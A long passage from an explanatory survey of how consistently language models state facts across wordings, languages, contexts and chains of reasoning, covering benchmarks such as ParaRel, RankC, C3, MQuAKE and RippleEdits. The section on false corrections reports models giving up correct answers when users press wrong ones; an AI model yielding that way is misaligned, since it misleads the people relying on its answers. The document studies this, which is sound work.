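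When a question has several right answers, a model can give different answers without being wrong. Asked in three wordings which country borders Albania, BERT-large answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. Greece and Kosovo are both right, but Turkey is an error. Elazar and colleagues therefore score consistency on these relations separately and call it determinism, which was 53% for BERT-large. Testers can also turn each fact into a claim, such as "Albania shares a border with Greece", and ask whether it is true, which has only one right answer.

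### The same question in another language

A translation is a paraphrase in which nearly every word changes. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used existing multilingual datasets. They kept only the questions that were available, with all their candidate answers, in each of 17 languages, and made a smaller set that covers 53. Their measure, RankC, compares how a model ranks the candidates in two languages. For a question with $N$ candidates,

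$$\text{consist}(q, q') = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}},$$

where $P@j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two languages have in common. RankC is the average over all questions. The weights $w_j$ shrink quickly, so the top candidate matters most.

Suppose a model ranks three candidates for Steve Jobs's employer as Apple, Google, Microsoft in English. The weights for the top one, top two and top three candidates are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the Spanish order is Apple, Microsoft, Google, the overlaps are 1, ½ and 1, and the score is 88%. If the Spanish order is Google, Apple, Microsoft, the overlaps are 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 33%. As in ParaRel, the score doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

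Average consistency between languages was low for every model that Qi and colleagues tested, and lowest for BLOOM-3b, at 25%. Increasing BLOOM's size fivefold raised its accuracy by about five points but its consistency by only two. Answers tended to agree more between languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish, English and Vietnamese, or Russian and Ukrainian. When the researchers edited a model so that it gave a new fact in English, the change carried over only to languages in which its answers were already highly consistent with those in English.

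Models seem to answer inconsistently across languages partly because they do not always connect the different names for the same person or place. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently when they fail to match these names. This is a correlation, but prompts that helped the model match the names also improved consistency.

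The problem persists in larger and more recent models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models in six languages and found that the accuracy of several models with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably by language. RankC is unsuitable for models that return only text, but the method in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) works with them. The paper sampled ten answers at each of two temperatures, translated them into English and compared how often each answer appeared. All four models the paper tested, including Llama 4 Maverick, gave unstable answers across languages.

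*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids rewarding repeated mistakes by starting from what the model gets right in English:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - P(\text{other language wrong} \mid \text{English right}).$$

If a model labels 80 claims correctly in English and 60 of those correctly in Greek, it scores 75%. The claims are true-or-false, so random answers in Greek would still score about 50%. The score also ignores claims the model labels correctly only in Greek.

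A model can know a fact but fail to recall it when asked in a particular language. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o with questions about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points when they told a model to consider where the fact came from, choose a language to work in and translate its answer back, but by only six when the model reasoned in the question's own language. Since the models had no outside information, some of their earlier wrong answers must have been failures of recall.

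Consistency also rose, by more than the improved accuracy could explain. Gains in accuracy tend to raise consistency because two right answers always agree, but the two do not always improve together. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models on the same facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those used in training, but not the highest consistency. The largest gains in consistency came from another method, and they did not carry over to freely written answers.

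### The same question in another setting

A tester can also keep the fact the same and change the context in which it is asked. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) replaced direct questions with short scenes. Instead of asking for Germany's capital, for example, a tester can describe Alex arriving in Germany and heading for the political capital, then ask which city Alex goes to. Across nine open models and 1,742 facts, recall generally fell in all five languages tested. It fell most for capitals, native languages and company headquarters, and barely changed for continents.

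Part of this drop may come from the test itself. The model had to work out whom and what the question referred to in the scene. The grader also accepted a reply only if it began with the right answer, so "Alex goes to Berlin" would have failed even if Berlin was correct. Three solved examples in each prompt showed the expected format, which probably limited such failures.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, left the question itself untouched and put an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, they preceded a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019 with "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." Their measure, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, takes four steps:

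1. Sample 30 answers to the original question.
2. Sample 30 more with various neutral sentences in front of it.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Rescale the distance to run from 0 to 1, and subtract it from 1.

Formally, with $P$ for the original distribution of answers and $P^{\mathcal{E}}$ for the distribution with added sentences,

$$\text{C3} = 1 - \tilde{D}\left(P, P^{\mathcal{E}}\right).$$

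The distance $\tilde{D}$ is usually a rescaled maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. A simplified version for short answers treats two answers as either equivalent or not. Before rescaling, the squared distance is then the sum of the squared differences in how often each answer appears. If a model answers A in 90% of the original samples and B in 10%, but splits evenly after the added sentences, the sum is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. The maximum is 2, which occurs when each set contains only one answer and the two answers differ. Dividing 0.32 by 2 and taking the square root gives a distance of 0.4, so C3 is 0.6.

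To see whether C3 predicts correctness, Wu and colleagues compared it with agreement among repeated samples, agreement among paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer receives a higher score than a wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated samples | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
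| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

The figures are averages over 16 models. The paper's total of 26 includes ten more that the researchers tested only on MMLU statistics. C3 does best on every benchmark, but only slightly better than repeating the question on the two factual tests. Paraphrasing does slightly worse than repetition on every benchmark, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to rewordings that change the meaning.

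A model can score high on C3 without knowing the answer. This happens when it gives the same wrong answer with and without the extra sentence, and the researchers found a cluster of such questions in MMLU statistics. By the formal definition, a model that guesses equally widely in both conditions also scores high, because the two distributions match. A tester should therefore also check how much the answers vary within each condition.

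### After a false correction

A conversation can affect an answer more strongly than a neutral sentence. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with 1,500 factual questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly in two wordings. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, 313 questions remained. The researchers then pressed the model up to four times to accept a particular wrong answer, moving from simple contradiction to an appeal to authority. It gave in on 300 of them.

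The researchers saved each conversation at the point where the model gave in, then asked the question again with different parts of the history removed. In a controlled follow-up on 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the following numbers of right answers:

| What the model could still see | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 of 46 |
| The first question and its correct answer | 32 of 46 |
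| The first question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
| Nothing before the new question | 41 of 46 |

In most of these cases the model could still produce the fact, but the conversation had made it less accessible. The result may not apply widely, since the corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant. Larger hosted models gave in 87 times, and their later answers were right in 79 of those cases with the conversation kept and in 75 with a fresh one. The size of the effect is uncertain even for Llama, because an earlier run of the 46 cases with the whole conversation gave seven right answers instead of 16.

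The wording of the pressure also mattered. Dutta and colleagues tested twelve alternatives to their standard way of contradicting the model. On average, the alternatives persuaded the three tested models 13 to 29 percentage points less often. A claim that a model abandons facts under pressure therefore needs to be tested with several wordings of both the pressure and the question.

Clearing the conversation is a poor general remedy because it also removes useful corrections. Whenever an answer changed, the researchers asked the question again in two wordings, without the earlier conversation, and returned the answer only if the two responses agreed. When the user's correction was true, this reduced the number of correct final answers from 163 of 200 to none.

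### Detecting what a model does not know

If answers depend this much on wording and context, so might any method that uses them to decide whether a model knows something. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested six such methods. Four of them work with answers alone:

- asking the model how confident it is
- asking whether its answer was correct
- asking whether it needs more information
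- adding "none of the above" to the options and treating that choice as a sign of ignorance

The other two use token probabilities and an activation classifier.

The researchers changed the prompts in four ways that should not affect what a model knows: adding spaces, shuffling the answer options, introducing a typo, or putting one solved example before the question. They then compared which questions each method classed as known and unknown before and after the change. For each class, they divided the number of questions in it both before and after the change by the number in it before or after. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratios, a kind of average that stays low if either ratio is low.

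Counting matching verdicts can overstate a method's consistency, as an invented example shows. Suppose a method classes 100 of 1,000 questions as unknown before the change and 100 after it, with 50 in common. Its verdicts match on 90% of all questions. But of the 150 questions it classes as unknown at least once, it classes only 50 as unknown both times. For known questions, the overlap is 850 of 950. Together, these overlaps give a score of 0.49.

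These are the scores for Mistral-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects:

| Method | Spaces | Shuffled options | Typo | Solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Activation classifier | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| "None of the above" | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| More information needed? | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
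| Was the answer correct? | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The 0.04 figure probably arose because the model copied the solved example, in which the answer to the question about needing more information was "No". Larger models were not reliably more stable. Among Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the "none of the above" method was most stable at 3 billion.

The methods also contradicted one another. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, stated confidence and "none of the above" gave the same verdict on only 7% of questions, compared with 54% on MMLU. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so on HellaSwag one method was accepting most of the questions the other rejected. Some of the instability comes from badly chosen thresholds in the methods that use a confidence score. The usual procedure sometimes set the threshold as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Replacing such extremes with 0.5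 raised the stated-confidence method's score on HellaSwag with shuffled options from 0.05 to 0.48.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the detection methods, but some of it may come from the models. When they added a solved example, the token-probability method classed almost the same set of MMLU questions as known. But Mistral-7B changed its answer on 32% of the questions classed as known both times, and at most one of the two answers could be right.

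## Consistency along a chain of facts

Paraphrase tests check one fact at a time, so they miss failures to combine facts.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They took the questions for which a model answered every sub-question correctly, and calculated how often it got the chained question wrong:

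$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{\text{all sub-questions right, chained question wrong}}{\text{all sub-questions right}}.$$

An earlier study tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the models consistently failed to combine hops they could solve separately. That paper confirms the gap in newer models, using a larger set of tasks that includes finding the birth year of a book's author. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes the gap as persistent and adds that the failures vary across domains and settings.

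Published gaps are hard to compare because their denominators differ. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the gap as a proportion of examples, which could mean all examples. Suppose a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 400 of 1,000 two-hop questions but gets 160 of those 400 two-hop questions wrong. The gap is 40% by the formula above but 16% as a share of all two-hop questions.

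How often a model fails to combine facts it can state separately also depends on the facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions whose sub-questions the model had answered correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used facts about 100,000 invented people. For a held-out group of these people, a model could name a person's friend and that friend's birthday, but it almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. Birthdays are hard to guess, so a model would rarely answer correctly by luck.

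### Two failures of self-consistency

Measuring the compositionality gap requires an answer key. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of consistency that are measured by comparing a model's answers with one another.

*Hypothetical consistency* means that a model can predict its own answer. Suppose it answers "Everything Everywhere All At Once" when asked for the best movie of 2022. If a tester then asks how it would answer that question, it should give the same title, not "Turning Red". This matters for chains because a model has to choose a movie before it can give the runtime of the best movie of 2022.

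*Compositional consistency* means that a model's final answer stays the same when the tester replaces part of the question with the model's own answer to that part. If a model names "Everything Everywhere All At Once" as the best movie of 2022, it should give the same runtime for "the best movie of 2022" as for that title. The test works even though the best movie is a matter of opinion. It resembles Yang and colleagues' comparison of two-hop and one-hop prompts, except that the model supplies the bridge entity (here, the movie).

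To test hypothetical consistency, Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out their own continuation of a text from five options. Three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance (20%). The strongest GPT-3 model scored 26–31% on Wikipedia text and 30–37% on everyday dialogue, and GPT-4 reached 59.9% on dialogue. These figures are only loosely relevant to chains of facts, because recognising a few words of its own text is quite different for a model from predicting a factual answer.

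One test of compositional consistency used arithmetic. If a model answered "6" to 2 × 3, for example, the test compared its answers to (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) and 6 + (6 / 2). Every model was consistent less than half the time. The score also required the answer to 2 × 3 to be correct, so a model that answered "7" and then gave "10" for both (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) and 7 + (6 / 2) would have counted as inconsistent, even though its final answers matched. This requirement explains few of the failures, because in 90% of the inconsistent cases the first answer was right but the two final answers differed.

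### When the failure is one of recall

A model can fail a chained question simply because it did not recall one of the facts. If it recalls each fact with probability $r$, and the recalls are independent, the chance of recalling all $k$ facts in a chain is

$$P(\text{all recalled}) = r^k.$$

If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will recall every fact it needs for 81% of two-fact questions, 66% of four-fact questions and 43% of eight-fact questions. Even if it combined facts perfectly, it would still fail about a third of the four-fact questions.

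Asking the sub-questions first solves this problem only if recall is stable. If a model always recalls 90% of facts and never recalls the rest, correct answers to the sub-questions show that it will also recall those facts in the chain. But if it recalls every fact nine times out of ten, it may still miss a fact in the chain after answering the sub-question correctly. Real models probably fall in between, since recall depends on the wording. The multiplication is also approximate, because a model may recall or miss facts about similar subjects together.

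### The double gate

In May 2026, a preprint proposed a stricter test. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, add a check for stable recall before they count a wrong answer as a failure of combination. For a question such as "Which came first, the telephone or powered flight?", the procedure is:

1. Ask about each fact in several wordings, and continue only if the model is right every time.
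2. Ask each sub-question by itself, and continue only if every answer is right.
3. Ask the chained question.

The share of wrong answers in the last step is the *residual composition failure* rate. The stability check removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check and lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unstable recall had therefore inflated the failure rate, but most of the measured failure remained.

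The main benchmark has 390 questions built from 79 facts about historical events. Models had to order two events, rank several, or find events that happened after a given date or within an interval. The number of facts in a question, which the paper calls its depth, ranges from 2 to 11. Because these questions require comparing dates and have no bridge entity, the results may not apply to questions like the one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

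The paper describes its models as having 7 to 13 billion parameters, but all those in the main results have 7 or 8 billion. The base models had too little stable recall to test, possibly because they handled the instructions badly. These are the results for three models with similar recall:

| Model | Later training | Stable recall | Failures with two facts | Failures with eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
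| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for correct final answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 | 30 of 37 |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 | 15 of 15 |

With four facts, the failure rate was already 57% for Qwen3 and 70% for Qwen2.5. The text also gives Qwen3's rate at eight facts as 92.3%, perhaps because the paper groups the questions in more than one way.

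Yu and colleagues emphasise the difference between models on two-fact questions, where failure rates range from 0% to 47%. But each rate rests on 25 or fewer deliberately easy control questions, about events more than 50 years apart. DeepHermes failed nine of 19, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. On a separate set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes failed 16.4%, Qwen2.5 failed 10.8% and Qwen3 failed none. On a harder set, Qwen3 failed 3.4% and the other two failed 40–50%. Qwen3's lead on short questions therefore looks real, but its size depends heavily on the questions. The models differ in more than their later training, so this comparison can't show what caused the lead.

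### Training a model to combine facts

To compare training methods more fairly, the researchers trained several copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two and four facts. Rewarding correct answers reduced the failure rate on four-fact questions from 69.8% to 24.5%. Training directly on the correct answers lowered it only to 63.8%, and training on written reasoning raised it to 76.9%.

They also varied the depths used in training with rewards. The last two rows had a larger training budget:

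| Depths in training | Two facts | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The gains were large at depths included in training and smaller at greater depths. However, the training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly the numbers of benchmark questions at those depths, and the paper describes no separate test questions. The models may therefore have been trained on the same questions used to test them. Simple memorisation does not obviously explain the gains, since the copy trained on the correct answers barely improved. The depths left out of training provide cleaner evidence. The gain from training on chains of two and four facts was 19 points at six facts and seven at eight.

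### More reasoning, and some doubtful grades

The standard prompt allowed only one to four sentences of reasoning. When the researchers switched on longer reasoning, Qwen3 correctly answered 23 of 32 questions it had previously failed: 13 of 18 with four facts, seven of ten with six, and three of four with eight. The overall failure rate fell from 56.8% to 28.6% with four facts, to 18.8% with six, and from 92.3% to 23.1% with eight. According to the introduction, the reduction was three- to fivefold, but by the paper's own figures it was twofold with four facts and fourfold with eight.

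Telling Qwen2.5 to reason step by step also reduced its failure rate with four facts from 69.8% to 39.3%, although its stable recall had dropped by ten points. Many of the original failures therefore depended on how much the model wrote before answering.

All these percentages are less certain because Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its strict grading can count correct combinations as failures. A human checked a sample in which disputed cases were overrepresented. Among 225 graded answers, Gemini accepted only 56.5% of those the human considered right, and only 23.7% of Qwen2.5's.

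Some answer keys are also faulty. In a side test, a model had to name something that happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. It answered with Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct, but was marked wrong because the key listed the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another key places the French Revolution between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War.

The paper's claim that models fail just as often when the prompt supplies the facts is also unreliable. In one group of 33 spatial questions, the table shows that Qwen2.5 answered 97% correctly, which is all but one. But it also shows 11 failures among the 12 questions in that group that passed the sub-question check.

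*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence on facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers gave models passages with fictional facts and misleading alternatives. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 20.9% on two-hop questions to 7.4% on four-hop questions. The four-hop questions also came with more misleading passages, so the extra hops may not explain the whole drop.

### Changing one fact to see what follows

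Another way to test whether a model connects facts is to change one of them. If the model combines stored facts to answer a chained question, changing a fact in the chain should change the answer. The answer would not change if the model had only memorised an association between the first subject and the final answer.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built a benchmark on this principle. One example asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The testers make two false edits, and the rest of the chain should follow:

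| Fact | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

MQuAKE tests whether editing a fact in a language model also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar. Two made-up edits then name James Watt as the creator and place the University of Glasgow in Beijing, so the right answer becomes Beijing. The edits don't include the fact that Watt worked for the university, so the model has to supply that link itself. A second part of the benchmark uses real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister.

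The researchers tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used only chains whose original facts it could recall. Before any editing, it answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly, which implies a compositionality gap of 59.5%. The gap was this large even though the model got credit if any of three wordings of a question produced the right answer.

After GPT-J's weights were edited with a method called MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts, and in 91.3% of cases it recalled every fact in the chain. But it answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 11.8%.

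These results may reflect a weakness in the editing method more than an inability to combine facts. An edit can change the answer to a direct question without changing what the model recalls in the middle of a chain. Zhong, Wu and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and stored the edits in a separate list. The model split each question into sub-questions and checked its answers against the list. GPT-J then answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, close to its score before editing.

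### RippleEdits and later work

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, a consistent model should meet all of these:

- **Logical generalisation:** Prince is also Carminowe's sibling.
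- **Compositionality I:** The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's.
- **Compositionality II:** The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe.
- **Subject aliasing:** Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling.
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother is still the same person.

The researchers counted only successful edits and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, which largely rules out missing facts as an explanation for failures. Methods that edit weights averaged 38–66% across the criteria. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but did much worse on most consequences that required combining facts.

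The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With Llama 7B, this beat the weight-editing method ROME by 29 points on average. A tester who has access only to a model's answers can use the same approach, but it tests whether the model can combine a fact in the prompt with facts it has stored, which is easier to arrange than changing the stored facts.

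In at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined in each setting, the model declined to answer or gave a new wrong answer instead of keeping its old one. A tester who checked only whether an answer had changed would therefore mistake many errors for successful updates.

Both benchmarks remained in use in 2025 and 2026. *ChainEdit* (2025) focuses on logical generalisation, which it calls the most challenging category in RippleEdits, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two compositional categories. The original GPT-2 results suggest that which category is hardest depends on the editing method. ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each compositional category, whereas another method, MEND, scored 39.1% on logical generalisation and only 17.0% and 13.6% on the compositional categories.

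MQuAKE scores from before and after September 2024 may not be directly comparable, because its creators corrected conflicting edits in the main 3,000-question subset that month. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses the benchmark and GPT-J, a 2021 model, and separates edits to the first hop from edits to the second. Editing weights requires internal access, so this kind of test provides little evidence about the strongest commercial models.

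### Finding the hop where a chain breaks

Comparing final answers shows that a chain failed, but not at which step. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore also scores the intermediate answers to MQuAKE questions. Its "hop-wise" accuracy counts a question as solved only if every step the model writes matches the correct chain, so a right answer reached through a wrong intermediate fact does not count.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, applied step-by-step scoring to newer models. Their benchmark has 967 four-hop questions, each with sub-questions and intermediate answers that human reviewers checked. One question takes these steps:

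1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was his country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many different three-member committees can be formed from seven candidates? 35.
4. Which Irish political party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

The chained question asks for the party without giving Shaw, Ireland or 35. Models chose from four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on each step and on the whole question, in percent:

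| Model and prompt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, step by step | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.9 |
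| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, step by step | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 72.6 |

The last step was the weakest for every model, partly because earlier mistakes carried over. With direct prompting, the average error rate on this step was 33.0% when models had to use their own previous answers and 28.3% when they received the correct ones. So most of the errors came from the step itself, which in the example requires both a subtraction and knowledge of when Irish parties were founded.

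The step scores also help separate missing facts from failures to combine them. Based on its direct scores, GPT-5.4 would get all four steps right only about 42% of the time if errors were independent. Missed steps could therefore explain many of its errors on whole questions. They cannot explain all the errors that Gu and colleagues observed, because models averaged only about 60% on the whole question with direct prompting even when they answered all four sub-questions correctly. Some of the remaining errors may still be failures of recall, since some correct answers to the sub-questions may have been lucky guesses, and the researchers did not check whether those answers were stable.

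Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points. The benefit shrank as models answered more sub-questions wrong, and it disappeared when they got three wrong (−0.7 points). This reasoning helped models use facts they could recall, but it did not make up for facts they were missing.

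## Chains answered without written reasoning

Written reasoning helps with chained questions partly because it puts the bridge entity in the text. Once a model has written "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", the remaining question is close to the one-hop question about Stevie Wonder's mother. A model that has to answer at once must find the bridge entity and use it within its activations, which researchers call latent reasoning.

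Answering without written reasoning is harder because the model has to fit both hops into a single pass through its stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Each layer updates the activations at every token, using the output of the layer below at that token and, through a mechanism called attention, at earlier tokens. Results can therefore move up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down. Writing words out gets around this limit because the model reads them in again at the first layer.

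A right answer alone does not show latent reasoning, because it may come from a memorised association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Other researchers have looked for the bridge entity inside the network.

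### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, which supplied the "Superstition" example, looked for each hop separately. Its dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts, covering 52 types of chain such as "mother of song's singer". The study tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, the researchers took the activations at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the network's output step to them early, after layer $l$ instead of after the last layer. This gives a log probability for "Stevie", the first token of the bridge entity's name:

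$$\text{EntRec}^{l} = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^{l})\,\mathbf{W}_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ is the output of layer $l$, LayerNorm rescales it, and $\mathbf{W}_U$ turns the result into a score for each token. The researchers then changed the song to "Thriller" and counted how often the original prompt had the higher score. The word "Superstition" might raise the score by itself, so they also ran a version that kept the song but changed the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

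For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made the model treat the two-hop prompt more like the one-hop prompt. They measured the similarity between the two sets of output probabilities, $\mathbf{p}_2$ and $\mathbf{p}_1$, as

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(\mathbf{p}_2, \mathbf{p}_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(\mathbf{p}_1, \mathbf{p}_2),$$

where the cross-entropy $H$ is larger the worse one distribution predicts the other. They calculated what would happen if they shifted $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ very slightly in the direction that raises EntRec fastest, and counted how often CnstScore would rise too. The table gives the frequencies at the best layer. Chance is 50% in every row.

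| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is stronger in the largest model, but the evidence for the second hop does not get stronger with model size. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger models. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

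These percentages count how often a score went up, so they do not mean the model identified Stevie Wonder in 71% of prompts. The method also follows only one route, through one layer at a time, and may miss a second hop that the network makes elsewhere. Results varied widely by type of chain, with up to 12 of the 52 types showing strong evidence of both hops in the 70B model. The abstract describes the pathway as present in more than 80% of prompts of these types, but the threshold for both hops together was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

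### When the bridge entity comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason for failures at the second hop. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer Yoko Ono. To find out where each name emerges, they used a method called Patchscopes:

1. Run the prompt and save the activation at one token after one layer.
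2. Start a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one, and let the model continue.

If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the saved activation encoded him. The researchers applied this method to six open models. They first removed questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared the two-hop questions that a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately.

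Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the last token of a phrase like "the performer of Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The answer appeared in later layers, at the final token of the prompt. For questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared on average at about layer 8 of 40, and the answer at about layer 17. They concluded that the two hops happen one after the other, and that the second can fail because the model identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that could have looked up the next fact.

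They tested this with back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the saved activation at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the bridge entity passed through the early layers a second time. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable, and the share of failed questions that the model answered correctly after back-patching at the final token.

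| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

The repairs support the idea that a second pass through the early layers can help. The timing is weaker evidence, since the bridge entity came later in failed questions for only four of the six models, and barely later in Llama 2 7B. The repair rates are also generous, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs. Patching in unrelated activations the same number of times would show how many repairs were due to chance.

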